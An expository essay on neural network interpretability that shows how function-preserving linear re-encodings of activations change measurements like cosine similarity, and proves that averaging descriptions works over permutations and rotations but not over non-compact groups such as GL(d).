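# Averaging interpretability descriptions over non-compact symmetry groups of neural network activations

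## Activations, equivalent encodings and the groups that relate them

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal activations, but the values of those activations depend partly on a choice of coordinates. Researchers can often re-encode the hidden activations with an invertible linear map and adjust the next layer's weights to match, without changing the function the network computes. One way to remove the dependence on coordinates would be to average a description of the activations over all the equivalent encodings. This average exists when the encodings differ only by permutations or rotations. It does not exist for the group of all invertible linear maps, because that group is non-compact (roughly, its members can stretch activations without limit) and has no uniform probability distribution.

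A network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, usually by multiplying it by a matrix of weights and then applying a simple nonlinear function. The list a layer produces for one input is that input's activation vector, h, with one entry for each of the layer's d neurons. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, compares activations to the variables of a computer program, where a line such as y = x + 5 explains little unless you know what x stands for. Putting the activation vectors of n inputs side by side gives a matrix H with d rows and n columns.

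Suppose the next layer starts by multiplying by a weight matrix W. Then H affects everything later in the network only through the product WH. Take any invertible d-by-d matrix D, replace H by DH, and replace W by WD⁻¹. The new product is

(WD⁻¹)(DH) = W(D⁻¹D)H = WH,

so every later layer receives the same numbers as before. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states this as a proposition and borrows the physicists' word "gauge" for the freedom to choose D. The identity is older than that. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, wrote it down for a layer with a bias and a nonlinearity, neither of which makes any difference, since both come after the product. Each pair of activations and matching weights is one encoding of the layer. One can always insert D as an extra step in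 the network, though real architectures differ a good deal in which D their existing weights can absorb.

Rescaling a layer's activations can change their cosine similarity even when the next layer's outputs stay the same. Suppose a two-neuron layer has activations u = (1, 1) for one input and v = (1, −1) for another. These vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the two lengths, is 0, and an analyst might conclude that the network treats the inputs as unrelated. Now apply D = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate. The activations become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with inner product 3 and length √5 each, so their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Changing the next layer's weights from (1, 3) to (1/2, 3) compensates for the doubling, so that layer still outputs 4 for the first input and −2 for the second.

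The value 0.6 depends on the choice of D. With D = diag(t, 1), the cosine is (t² − 1)/(t² + 1), which takes every value strictly between −1 and 1 as t ranges over the positive numbers. An invertible matrix can give any two activation vectors that don't lie on one line any cosine in this range, because some invertible matrix maps them to any other such pair.

### How far the measurements move in trained networks

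Cain tested this on two small trained networks. In each, Cain inserted an invertible map D at one hidden layer, multiplied the final classifier's weights by D⁻¹, and compared the geometry of the activations before and after. The first network was a two-layer perceptron trained on Digits, a small set of handwritten numerals. Its predictions stayed the same on every test input, and its raw class scores moved by at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The cosine similarity between pairs of hidden activations changed by 0.1328 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The two lists had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.7209, which is the number of members in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

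Cain takes that figure to mean that roughly 28% of neighbours change, which is probably too high. Two lists of ten that share eight members have a Jaccard overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. If the overlap is similar from input to input, a value of 0.72 therefore means that between eight and nine of the ten neighbours stay the same.

The second network was a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, with a test accuracy of 0.6823. The mean change in cosine was 0.0501 and the neighbour overlap was 0.7228, again with identical predictions. Cain doesn't say where D came from in either run, so we can't attribute the difference between 0.13 and 0.05 to the datasets or the architectures.

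A third experiment is more informative because it controls the strength of the re-encoding. Cain varied the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, on the CIFAR-10 activations. At condition number 1 the map is a rotation and the cosines don't change. At 20 the mean change in cosine was about 0.08, the overlap of the ten-neighbour lists was about 0.63, and the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of inputs. The mean change is far below what a map of that strength can do to some pairs. A map with condition number κ can give two perpendicular vectors a cosine as high as (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1), which is 0.995 at κ = 20 (and exactly 0.6 at κ = 2, so u and v are a worst case). Presumably few pairs of real activations line up with the stretch in this way. Nearest neighbours change more easily because a small shift is enough to reorder neighbours that are almost equally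 close.

Cain acknowledges that the networks are small, that the maps are inserted at a single layer, and that the residual connections and normalization layers in transformers may constrain the choice of encoding. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) later extended the finding to language models with a re-encoding test at nine strengths, each aggregated over the same 21 pairs of models. Agreement between the models' output distributions stayed constant throughout, while three measures of agreement between their activations got worse. One was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced to compare networks using the inner products between examples. Cain had expected CKA to be more robust than raw cosines to invertible maps, but Kornblith and colleagues claim only that it is unchanged by rotations and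 uniform scaling. The language-model result fits their narrower claim.

Rotations preserve lengths and angles, and therefore cosines, but some procedures still give different results after a rotation. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examined parallel analysis, a way of deciding how many principal components of the activations stand out from chance. This version shuffles the values of each coordinate separately, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. If all the variation in the data lies along one coordinate, shuffling doesn't change its variance, so the procedure finds no components. If the same data are rotated so that the variation spreads over three coordinates, shuffling destroys the correlations between them, and the procedure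 finds one component, given enough data points.

Karasan applied rotations to five language models of roughly 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and checked that their outputs stayed the same. In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79% of the texts. The downstream decision about whether a retrieved text contained the evidence for an answer flipped in 26% of cases. Repeating the shuffles with a new random seed and no rotation flipped none of 1,200 decisions. The changes in the count were small (a median of 2, from counts of around 39) but enough to flip decisions.

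### Groups, orbits and invariance

Such a family of transformations is called a group if it includes the transformation that does nothing, an inverse for each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. Four groups matter here. The permutations reorder the d coordinates. The orthogonal group O(d) consists of rotations and reflections (together called "rotations" for short). The positive scalings multiply each coordinate by its own positive number. The general linear group GL(d) consists of all invertible d-by-d matrices.

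GL(d) contains the other three groups, and rotations and positive scalings of individual coordinates are enough to generate it. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which writes any invertible matrix as a rotation, then a positive scaling of each coordinate, then another rotation. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of individual coordinates is invariant to every invertible linear map.

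A group acts on a set of objects when each member moves every object in a way that respects succession. Here D sends the encoding (H, W) to (DH, WD⁻¹), and applying D₁ and then D₂ has the same effect as applying the product D₂D₁ once. The orbit of an object is everything the group can turn it into. Its stabilizer is the set of group members that leave it where it is. For the vector u = (1, 1) the four groups give quite different answers:

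| Group, for d = 2 | Example | Orbit of u | Stabilizer of u | Compact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | swap the coordinates | u alone | the whole group | yes |
| O(2) | quarter turn | circle of radius √2 | the identity and the swap | yes |
| Positive scalings | diag(2, 1) | all vectors with two positive entries | the identity | no |
| GL(2) | any invertible matrix | all nonzero vectors | invertible matrices whose rows each sum to 1 | no |

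A function is invariant under a group if its value stays the same when the group acts on its input. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example f(z) = |z|, which is invariant under the change from z to −z. The sorted list of a vector's entries is invariant under permutations, its length under rotations, and the signs of its entries under positive scalings. A function of a single vector that is invariant under GL(d) can depend only on whether the vector is zero.

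A function is equivariant if transforming its input by a group element transforms its value in a known way, determined by the same element. The mean activation is equivariant because re-encoding the activations by D changes their mean m to Dm. A linear probe is a direction w chosen so that the inner product of w with the activation h predicts some property of the network's input. Re-encoding by D also transforms w, but by the inverse transpose of D, so the prediction stays the same.

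*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) observes that rotations preserve cosine similarity but general invertible linear maps do not. It also observes that the lowest loss a linear probe can reach is the same under all of these maps, because any probe on the old activations has a counterpart on the new ones with identical predictions, and vice versa. Minimizing the loss over probes is therefore a simple way to build an invariant from an equivariant object.

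Two activation matrices of the same size lie in the same GL(d) orbit if and only if they have the same row space, which is the set of all signals across the n inputs that can be formed as weighted sums of neurons. Any invariant description computed from H alone therefore depends only on what is linearly readable from the layer. In the running example the row space is the whole plane, as it would be for any two activations that don't lie on one line through the origin, which is why the angle between u and v could take any value.

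Whether averaging works depends on the last column of the table. A group of matrices is compact if it is bounded and closed. Bounded means that no entry of any member exceeds some fixed size, and closed means that whenever a sequence of members converges to a matrix, that matrix is also a member. The permutations are compact because there are finitely many of them. The rotations are compact because their entries lie between −1 and 1 and a limit of rotations is again a rotation. The scalings diag(t, 1) are not bounded, since they grow without limit as t increases, and not closed, since they approach diag(0, 1) as t shrinks towards 0, and that matrix has no inverse and so is not in the group. GL(d) contains these scalings and is neither bounded nor closed for the same reasons.

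### The proposal to average

A description is any output that an interpretability method computes from H, or from H and W. It may be a score such as a cosine similarity, a direction such as a probe, a set of features, or a text label for a neuron. The proposal is to replace a description q that depends on the encoding with its average over the orbit, which is the mean of q(DH, WD⁻¹) over every D in the group, with each D weighted equally.

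The closest precedent concerns inputs rather than encodings. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider networks whose predictions stay the same when one transforms the input, for instance by shifting a heartbeat recording in time. Some explanation methods give different explanations for the original and the shifted recording. Their remedy is to compute the explanation for every transformed version of the input and take the mean, which they prove to be invariant. They assume a finite group, so the mean is an ordinary sum divided by the number of terms. Extending the remedy to encodings means averaging over GL(d), which is infinite and non-compact. The argument for doing so runs:

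1. All the encodings (DH, WD⁻¹), with D in GL(d), are equivalent.
2. A description of the network should not depend on the choice among equivalent encodings.
3. Averaging a description over all of them, with equal weight, is a well-defined operation whose result no longer depends on the choice.

If all three hold, the averaged description is the one to report.

The first premise follows from algebra if "equivalent" means "computes the same function", but it is less secure if the word means more than that. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent is sensitive to the encoding, since even in a linear model it learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. The premise therefore applies to a frozen network, because two encodings that now agree on every output would diverge if training resumed.

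People who work on interpretability disagree more about the second premise. *coordinate free interpretability theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, endorses a stronger form of it, that interpretability tools should give the same answer under any reversible change of coordinates, linear or not. Karasan requires it of any statistic interpreted as a property of the model's function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds the practical hope that a representation which ignores redundant ways of writing the same network is likely to be easier to interpret, and offers some evidence that the parts of such a representation interact more sparsely.

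The LessWrong essay acknowledges a drawback of complete freedom of coordinates. One can always find a system in which a layer looks sparse, so finding sparsity gives no information about the network. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result for similarity scores. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activation vectors of those inputs are linearly independent, then every score that is invariant under invertible linear maps gives the same value whatever the activations are, because the neurons' responses to the n inputs span all of n-dimensional space. They also find that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information that a fully invariant score discards. They settle for invariance under rotations and uniform scaling.

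Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study a ring of model neurons whose preferred directions can all turn together without any loss of information about the stimulus. The turn changes the similarity between the responses to two perpendicular stimuli from 0 to as much as one-half. They say the similarity's dependence on the turn "may be either a bug or a feature", depending on the scientific goal.

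That seems right, and it narrows the second premise without refuting it. If the claim that a network represents two inputs as similar is meant as a fact about the function the network computes, it can't rest on a number that an equivalent encoding would change from 0 to 0.6. But someone studying how training arranged one particular network's activations may want the information that invariance discards. The premise also needs rewording for probes and other directions. These should be equivariant, meaning that they change with the activations, because a direction that stayed fixed while the activations moved would be wrong.

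The third premise is different because its truth does not depend on the choice of scientific goal. It holds for permutations because there are finitely many of them, and re-encoding only changes the order of their terms in the sum. There are infinitely many rotations, so equal weight has to mean a probability distribution over the group that re-encoding leaves unchanged. GL(d) would also need such a distribution, and it would have to cover matrices of every magnitude.

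## Averaging a description over permutations or rotations

Write E for an encoding (H, W) and gE for its re-encoding (gH, Wg⁻¹). If G is a finite group with |G| members, such as the permutations, the average of a description q is

q̄(E) = (1/|G|) Σ q(gE), with one term for each g in G.

Mathematicians call the operation that turns q into q̄ the Reynolds operator. A compact group such as O(d) has infinitely many members, so an integral replaces the sum:

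q̄(E) = ∫ q(gE) dλ(g).

Here λ is the Haar probability measure, the uniform distribution over the group. Every compact group has exactly one. For rotations of the plane about the origin, it spreads probability evenly over all angles.

To see that q̄ is invariant, re-encode E by any group member h and average again:

q̄(hE) = ∫ q(g(hE)) dλ(g)

= ∫ q((gh)E) dλ(g)

= ∫ q(kE) dλ(k) = q̄(E).

The second line holds because applying h and then g is the same as applying gh, and the third renames gh as k. The proof needs two properties of λ. The renaming is allowed because λ is translation-invariant, meaning that multiplying every member of a region of the group by h doesn't change the region's measure. The total of λ is also 1, which makes the integral a true average, with a finite value whenever q is bounded. In a finite group both properties hold because every member has the same weight, 1/|G|.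 (GL(d) has a translation-invariant measure too, but its total is infinite.)

If the distribution isn't translation-invariant, the result is weaker. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) average attribution maps, which mark the pixels that contribute to an image classifier's output, over small rotations and similar transformations. Their distribution is concentrated near the identity transformation, so they claim only that the averaged map moves consistently with the image under small transformations.

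Directions need an equivariant version of the average. Re-encode by g, compute the direction, carry it back to the original coordinates with g⁻¹, and then average:

q̃(E) = ∫ g⁻¹ q(gE) dλ(g).

The same renaming shows that q̃(hE) = h q̃(E). The formula covers probes as well as mean activations, because the inverse transpose of a permutation or rotation matrix is the matrix itself.

### Projection and continuity

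If q is invariant, every q(gE) equals q(E), and because λ has total mass 1, the average is also q(E). Averaging twice therefore has the same effect as averaging once, so the Reynolds operator is a projection. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) uses this to split any function with a finite mean square into its average and a remainder that averages to zero. If the inputs come from a distribution that the group leaves unchanged, the two parts are orthogonal, and the average is the closest invariant function to the original in mean squared error.

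This gives a statistical reason to average. If the correct answer is invariant and the inputs meet the same condition, averaging a method's estimates lowers their expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the remainder, so it can't increase the error. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (Zhou, Foit and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks that others had trained to predict physical simulations. For a simulated fluid full of rod-like particles, averaging over the eight rotations and reflections of a square cut the one-step error from 0.063 to 0.035, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1. Averaging didn't help on a shear-flow dataset, whose starting conditions break the symmetry. The benefit for interpretability would likewise depend on whether the right description is invariant.

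Averaging over a compact group also preserves continuity. A small change in E changes q(gE) only slightly for each g, and compactness gives one small bound on the change that holds for all g. The average can't change by more than that bound. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) lists continuity preservation among the properties often missing from substitutes for the full average that take less computation.

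### How much information the average keeps

Averaging the description "the value of neuron 1" for a given input over all d! permutations gives the mean activation across neurons, because each neuron's value comes first in (d − 1)! of them. This mean is 1 for u = (1, 1) and 0 for v = (1, −1). *A Bayesian Approach to Invariant Deep Neural Networks* (2021) has a matrix version of the same calculation. The four quarter turns of a square image with four pixels are 4-by-4 permutation matrices, and their average has 1/4 in every entry, so it replaces each pixel with the mean of all four.

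The mean activation loses much of the information in the activation vector, but an analyst can recover more by averaging several descriptions. The square of neuron 1's value averages to the mean square, its cube to the mean cube, and so on. The first d of these averages, starting with the mean, determine the whole list of values up to order. No permutation-invariant description of a single activation vector can contain more information than this unordered list.

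Rotations can remove much more. Suppose an analyst wants to measure how closely a vector lines up with individual neurons. One score is the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates after scaling the vector to length 1. In the plane the score is 1 for a vector along an axis and 1/2 for one halfway between the axes, such as u. For a unit vector at angle θ it is

cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ = 3/4 + (1/4) cos 4θ.

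Averaging over all rotations removes the cosine term and leaves 3/4 for every vector. Elesedy and Zaidi work through the general case in the plane, where averaging over rotations integrates out the angle and leaves a function of length alone. Here every vector has been scaled to length 1, so the average is a constant. In d dimensions the constant is 3/(d + 2).

So the average exists and is invariant and continuous, but it carries no information about the vector. The score measured alignment with the axes, and a rotation can give a vector any alignment. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) notes that different functions can have the same average, as the fourth-power score and the constant 3/4 do here.

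Rotational averages are more useful when the description compares inputs. For example, the product of neuron 1's values on two inputs, averaged over O(d), is the inner product of the two activation vectors divided by d. This average is 0 for u and v, and 1 for u with itself. The description refers to a particular neuron, just as the fourth-power score refers to the axes, but its average is informative because rotations preserve inner products. Two activation matrices of the same size lie in the same O(d) orbit exactly when all their inner products between inputs agree, so every averaged description computed from H is a function of those inner products.

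The invariant version loses the most information when the description is a direction. For example, re-encoding the activations by g changes their mean from m to gm. The average of gm over O(d) is zero, because the group contains −g for every g, and gm and −gm cancel. Any other direction that transforms with the activations also averages to zero. Averaging over permutations preserves only the mean of the coordinates, so averaging (3, −1) with its swapped copy (−1, 3) gives (1, 1).

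The equivariant version avoids the cancellation when the direction moves with the activations. It maps gm back to m before averaging, so every term is m and the average is m. A direction that doesn't depend on the activations still cancels. For example, if the description is always "the axis of neuron 1", mapping it back by every rotation spreads it evenly over all directions, so the average is zero.

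Many descriptions fall between these extremes. One example, in a two-neuron layer, is the axis of whichever neuron has the larger value for u. If we rotate u randomly, choose the axis, and rotate that axis back to the original coordinates, it usually points to one side of u. The components perpendicular to u cancel in the average, leaving √2/π, or about 0.45, times the unit vector along u. The equivariant average removes the dependence on the neuron axes and keeps the part of the description that rotates with the activations.

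Any symmetry that leaves an input unchanged must also leave an equivariant output unchanged. Swapping the coordinates leaves u = (1, 1) unchanged, so any equivariant direction computed from u alone has two equal entries and can't show that one neuron is more important. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) reports this problem in networks that classify molecules. In 25 molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups, an equivariant attribution method gave both groups equal scores. When the method's report listed only the ten highest-scoring bonds, it included exactly one of the two groups in 6 of the 25 cases, and which one it included depended on the order of an array.

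Xu and colleagues recommend reporting either whole orbits of tied bonds or a distribution over the alternatives. Such ties are probably much rarer among neurons than in molecules, because a permutation leaves H unchanged only if it swaps neurons that respond identically to all n inputs, such as neurons that never activate.

### Outputs that cannot be added

The Reynolds operator requires outputs whose weighted sums make sense. *Neural Network Symmetrisation in Concrete Settings* (2024) points out that the average may be undefined if the outputs don't form a convex space, which is one that contains every weighted average of its members. Real numbers and vectors form convex spaces, but vectors of length 1 don't, as the factor of 0.45 shows. One can still rescale their average to length 1 unless it is zero.

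Text labels cannot be averaged directly. If an automated method labels a neuron "legal documents" in one encoding and "French text" in another, no label is the average of the two. One could convert the labels to embeddings and average those, but the resulting vector may not correspond to any label.

Labels can't always be added, but their probabilities can, so one can report how often each label occurs across the encodings instead of an average label. For "the label of neuron 1" under permutations, this distribution gives each neuron's label a weight of 1/d, which is equivalent to listing all the labels without the neuron numbers. *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (2024) develops a related method that draws a random group member and returns the output for only that member. Two equivalent encodings then produce each label with the same probability, though two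 particular runs may disagree. Drawing group members uniformly still requires a uniform probability distribution over the group.

### Averaging explanations over input symmetries

Crabbé and van der Schaar, whose averaging over transformed inputs is the precedent for the proposal, also measured how well existing explanation methods respect such symmetries. They score an explanation e of an input x in two ways:

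Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)],

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), g e(x)].

The similarity s is the cosine for numerical explanations and the fraction of matching entries for categorical ones. A score of 1 means the explanation behaves as it should. Which score to use depends on the kind of explanation. A map of the important time steps in a heartbeat recording should shift with the recording, so the relevant property is equivariance. A list of influential training examples, or a verdict on whether a concept is present, should stay the same, so the relevant property is invariance.

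Several popular methods were not fully invariant or equivariant, even though the networks were exactly invariant. Feature-importance methods that compare the input with a random baseline input were not reliably equivariant. Methods that find influential training examples through the network's loss were always invariant, as the theory predicts, because the loss depends only on the prediction and the correct answer. Methods that use hidden activations, including concept classifiers, were invariant only when applied to a layer with invariant activations.

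Their theory also shows why the choice of group matters. When the input to an invariant network is transformed by a matrix in the group, the gradient is transformed by that matrix's inverse transpose. A rotation matrix equals its own inverse transpose, so the gradient rotates with the input. Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, one coordinate at a time. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this method is equivariant to permutations if the baseline is invariant, but the proof doesn't extend to rotations because they mix the coordinates before the multiplication.

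They then tested averaging as a fix, using concept classifiers on heartbeat recordings and images of clothing. For each input, they sampled symmetries without replacement and averaged the classifier's outputs over them. The invariance score rose steadily with the number of samples and reached 1 when they sampled the whole group. It rose faster for classifiers that represent a concept as a region of activation space than for those that use a single linear direction.

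Averaging changes the meaning of the output. A concept classifier outputs yes or no, and its average is the fraction of equivalent inputs for which it outputs yes. A value of 0.6 would mean that the classifier gives different answers for inputs that the network treats identically. Crabbé and van der Schaar advise readers to interpret the result this way, and they prefer methods that are invariant by design when they exist.

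They also found that the scores for feature importance can drop sharply when a network is only approximately invariant. This is less of a concern for re-encodings, which preserve the function exactly apart from rounding. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) criticizes this line of work for repairing explanations but not the model's own inconsistent use of evidence, which is also less of a concern for re-encodings. The metrics would need to change before they could be applied to GL(d), because cosine similarity depends on the encoding.

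### Cost and sampling

Averaging over all permutations is rarely practical. Twenty neurons have 20! permutations, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and layers in language models have hundreds or thousands of neurons.

Sometimes averaging over a small subset of the group gives exactly the same result as averaging over the whole group. *Equivariant and Invariant Reynolds Networks* (2021) calls such a subset a Reynolds design. For the value of neuron 1, or any power of it, the d cyclic shifts are enough, since they move each neuron into the first position exactly once. The fourth-power score in the plane needs only two rotations, the identity and an eighth of a turn, because the second flips the sign of cos 4θ and the two terms cancel. For u the two scores are 1/2 and 1, and their mean is 3/4. But a design depends on the description, and finding one requires knowing the description's formula, so most automated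 interpretability methods can't use this approach.

The general alternative is to average over k group members drawn at random. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the size of the group. If a description lies between −1 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 4,240 independent samples keep the error below 0.05 with 99% probability, for a layer of any size. Crabbé and van der Schaar used only 50 samples from permutation groups with far more than 10³² members, but they were estimating a score averaged over hundreds of test inputs, which also reduces the sampling error. A description of one particular encoding isn't averaged over inputs, so it doesn't get that reduction.

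Averaging over too few samples can increase error. When Zhou and colleagues averaged a simulation of turbulent gas over random shifts, using a single shift raised the first-step error from 0.142 to 0.171. With eight shifts, the error was 0.144 at the first step and 0.306 at the fifth, compared with an original fifth-step error of 0.350.

Sampling also gives up exact invariance. If the analyst fixes the samples g₁, …, g_k in advance, re-encoding by h replaces them with g₁h, …, g_kh, which is usually a different set and gives a somewhat different average. Drawing fresh samples each time gives every encoding the same distribution of results, but any two runs will still differ a little. For finite groups, sampling can use far fewer group members than the full average. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) reports that approximate symmetry requires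 exponentially fewer group members with nonzero weight than exact symmetry does. In all these cases, the samples approximate an average that exists.

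## Why general linear transformations have no invariant probability measure

Averaging over GL(d) with equal weight requires a translation-invariant probability distribution, one that gives any set A of invertible matrices the same probability as gA, the set of products gD with D in A, for every invertible matrix g. A short argument shows that no such distribution exists.

Define the size of a matrix D as s(D) = |det D|^(1/d), the d-th root of the absolute value of its determinant. The absolute determinant is the factor by which D multiplies volumes, so s(D) is a kind of average stretch per dimension. For diag(2, 1) it is √2, or about 1.41. Doubling every entry of D multiplies the determinant by 2^d and therefore doubles s(D). Now sort the invertible matrices into shells:

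shell k = all D with 2^k ≤ s(D) < 2^(k+1), for k = …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ….

Multiplying by 2 carries shell k onto shell k + 1, so an invariant probability measure would give every shell the same probability p. Every invertible matrix belongs to exactly one shell, so these probabilities would have to sum to 1. But there are infinitely many shells, so the sum is 0 if p is 0 and infinite if p is positive, which means no invariant probability measure exists.

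Nobody can draw a whole number uniformly at random, for the same reason. A finitely additive average avoids the infinite sum, but it is a weaker kind of average. No distribution weights all the encodings equally, so the third premise of the argument for averaging is false for GL(d).

The proof uses only one re-encoding, doubling, so it also works for much smaller groups. One example is the group of positive scalings of a single neuron, diag(t, 1, …, 1), which networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity allow. Shell k now contains the scalings with t from 2^k up to 2^(k+1). Doubling the neuron's scale moves each shell to the next, and the same contradiction follows. A single neuron with a free scale therefore rules out a uniform distribution for a layer of any width.

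### Matrices with determinant 1

Many descriptions, such as cosine similarity and CKA, don't depend on the overall scale of the activations. An analyst who uses them could fix the scale and average only over the matrices with determinant 1, which form the group SL(d). The shell proof doesn't apply to this group because all its matrices have s(D) = 1 and lie in shell 0. But SL(d) is still unbounded, since for d = 2 it contains diag(t, 1/t) for every positive t, and a different argument rules out a uniform distribution.

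Start with d = 2, and let K_R be the set of determinant-1 matrices that lengthen no vector by more than a factor of R. Every determinant-1 matrix lies in K_R for some whole number R, so some K_R must have positive probability, since otherwise the whole group would have probability 0. Suppose K₂ has probability 0.01, and consider its translates g_jK₂, where g_j = diag(5^j, 5^(−j)) for j = 0, 1, 2, ….

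No two of these translates overlap. If g_iK₂ and g_jK₂ had a matrix in common, with i < j, then g_ik = g_jk′ for some k and k′ in K₂, and so

g_i⁻¹g_j = kk′⁻¹.

A 2-by-2 matrix with determinant 1 has stretch factors r and 1/r, and its inverse has the same ones, so k′⁻¹ also lengthens no vector by more than a factor of 2. The right-hand side therefore lengthens no vector by more than a factor of 4. The left-hand side is diag(5^(j−i), 5^(i−j)), which lengthens vectors along the first axis by at least a factor of 5. This is a contradiction, so the translates are disjoint. By translation invariance each has probability 0.01, so 101 of them have a total probability above 1.

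Other values of R or of the probability change only how far apart the translates must be and how many are needed. In d dimensions, the inverse of a matrix in K_R lengthens vectors by a factor of at most R^(d−1), so any spacing factor above R^d works.

Lawrence and Harris (2023), in *Learning polynomial problems with SL(2,R)-Equivariance*, trained networks on polynomials in two variables. One task was to produce a matrix certifying that a polynomial is never negative, and the right certificate transforms predictably when SL(2,R) acts on the variables. They could not average over this group because it has no invariant probability measure, so they built the symmetry into each layer algebraically. They then proved that such a network cannot approximate every equivariant function. Their network failed to learn the certificate for the single polynomial x⁸ + y⁸, which an ordinary network and a network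 with only rotational symmetry both learned.

### The general theorem

The disjoint-translates argument shows that no non-compact, locally compact group has a uniform distribution. A group is locally compact if every element has a compact neighbourhood, as is the case for all the matrix groups discussed here. The lecture notes *The Haar Measure* prove that every locally compact group has a translation-invariant measure, called its Haar measure, which is unique up to a constant factor. The group's total measure is finite if and only if the group is compact.

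A compact group has finite total Haar measure because Haar measures are, by definition, finite on compact sets. For a non-compact group, take a compact neighbourhood K of the identity and keep choosing group members, each outside the translates of K by the members already chosen. *Haar Measure on LCH Groups* (Chen and Hull, 2016) explains that the choices never run out, because if finitely many translates of K covered the group, it would be a finite union of compact sets and therefore compact. A sufficiently small neighbourhood of the identity then has disjoint translates by all the chosen members. These translates have equal positive measure, so the group's total measure is infinite.

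Haar measure is unique up to a constant factor, so any translation-invariant probability distribution would have to be a multiple of it. Its total mass would then be infinite instead of 1, so no such distribution exists.

Searching GL(d) for a larger compact group does not get much beyond rotations either. For any compact group G of invertible matrices, averaging the inner product of gx and gy over all g in G gives a new inner product of x and y that every member of G preserves. In coordinates suited to that inner product, every member of G is a rotation. An analyst who wants an exact average must therefore use a group that preserves some inner product. But the choice of inner product determines lengths and angles, and averaging over GL(d) was meant to remove the dependence on that choice.

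### The Haar measure on GL(d)

On GL(d) the Haar measure has an explicit formula:

dμ(X) = dX / |det X|^d.

Here dX is Lebesgue measure, the ordinary volume in the d²-dimensional space of matrix entries. *The Haar Measure* derives the formula from a change of variables. Multiplying X by g applies g to each of the d columns of X. Each column contributes a factor of |det g|, so volume is multiplied by |det g|^d. The denominator is multiplied by the same factor, and the two cancel. For example, multiplying a 2-by-2 matrix by diag(2, 1) doubles both entries in its top row, which multiplies volume by 4, and |det g|² is also 4. Multiplying from the right acts on the rows and gives the same factor, so the measure is invariant under multiplication from either side.

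The simplest case, the scale t of a single neuron, shows why μ has infinite total measure and can't be normalized. The Haar measure is dt/t, so the scales between a and b have measure ln(b/a). Each doubling of the scale adds ln 2, and there are infinitely many doublings above and below any starting point.

For larger matrices, *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* (Mironenco and Forré, 2023) uses the polar decomposition, which factors every invertible matrix as PR, where R is a rotation and P is a symmetric matrix that stretches space by positive factors along perpendicular directions. The Haar measure splits into an invariant measure on the stretches and the uniform probability distribution on the rotations. Since the rotations have total measure 1, all the infinite mass comes from the stretches.

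Fixing the determinant removes only part of that mass. Among 2-by-2 matrices with determinant 1, those with condition number at most κ have measure proportional to (κ − 1)²/κ. The set with condition number up to 20 therefore has about 36 times the measure of the set with condition number up to 2, and more than half of the larger set's measure comes from matrices with condition numbers between 10 and 20. At any cutoff, over half of the measure lies in the upper half of the range. If an analyst excluded matrices above some large condition number and averaged uniformly over the rest, the most distorted encodings would dominate the result.

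Zhou and colleagues raise a related practical objection to averaging a trained predictor over a non-compact group. A predictor is typically reliable only near its training data, and the group can move inputs arbitrarily far from that data. The objection also applies to interpretability methods that rely on trained components, such as an automated labeller that has only seen activations at their natural scale.

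Integrating q(gE) against the Haar measure without dividing by the total gives an invariant result when the integral converges, by the same renaming of group elements as in the compact case. But the integral diverges for any nonzero constant, so this approach fails even for descriptions that are already invariant. It also fails for the cosine similarity of u and v. Doubling D doesn't change the cosine, so every shell contributes equally to the positive part of the integral, and likewise to the negative part. Both parts are therefore infinite, and their difference is undefined.

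### Averaging over directions only

Some descriptions, such as the fourth-power score, depend only on an activation vector's direction. Like GL(2) itself, the space of lines through the origin of the plane has no probability distribution that is invariant under GL(2), even though this space is compact and every invertible matrix maps lines to lines.

The uniform distribution over angles isn't invariant. Half of all lines lie within 45 degrees of the first axis, but after re-encoding by diag(2, 1) the share is about 70%. No other distribution works. Suppose an invariant distribution over lines exists, and let c(m) be the probability that a line has a slope between −m and m. The map diag(t, 1) stretches the first coordinate and divides every slope by t, so it carries the lines counted by c(m) onto those counted by c(m/t). Invariance requires c(m) = c(m/t) for every positive t, so c(m) has the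 same value c for every m.

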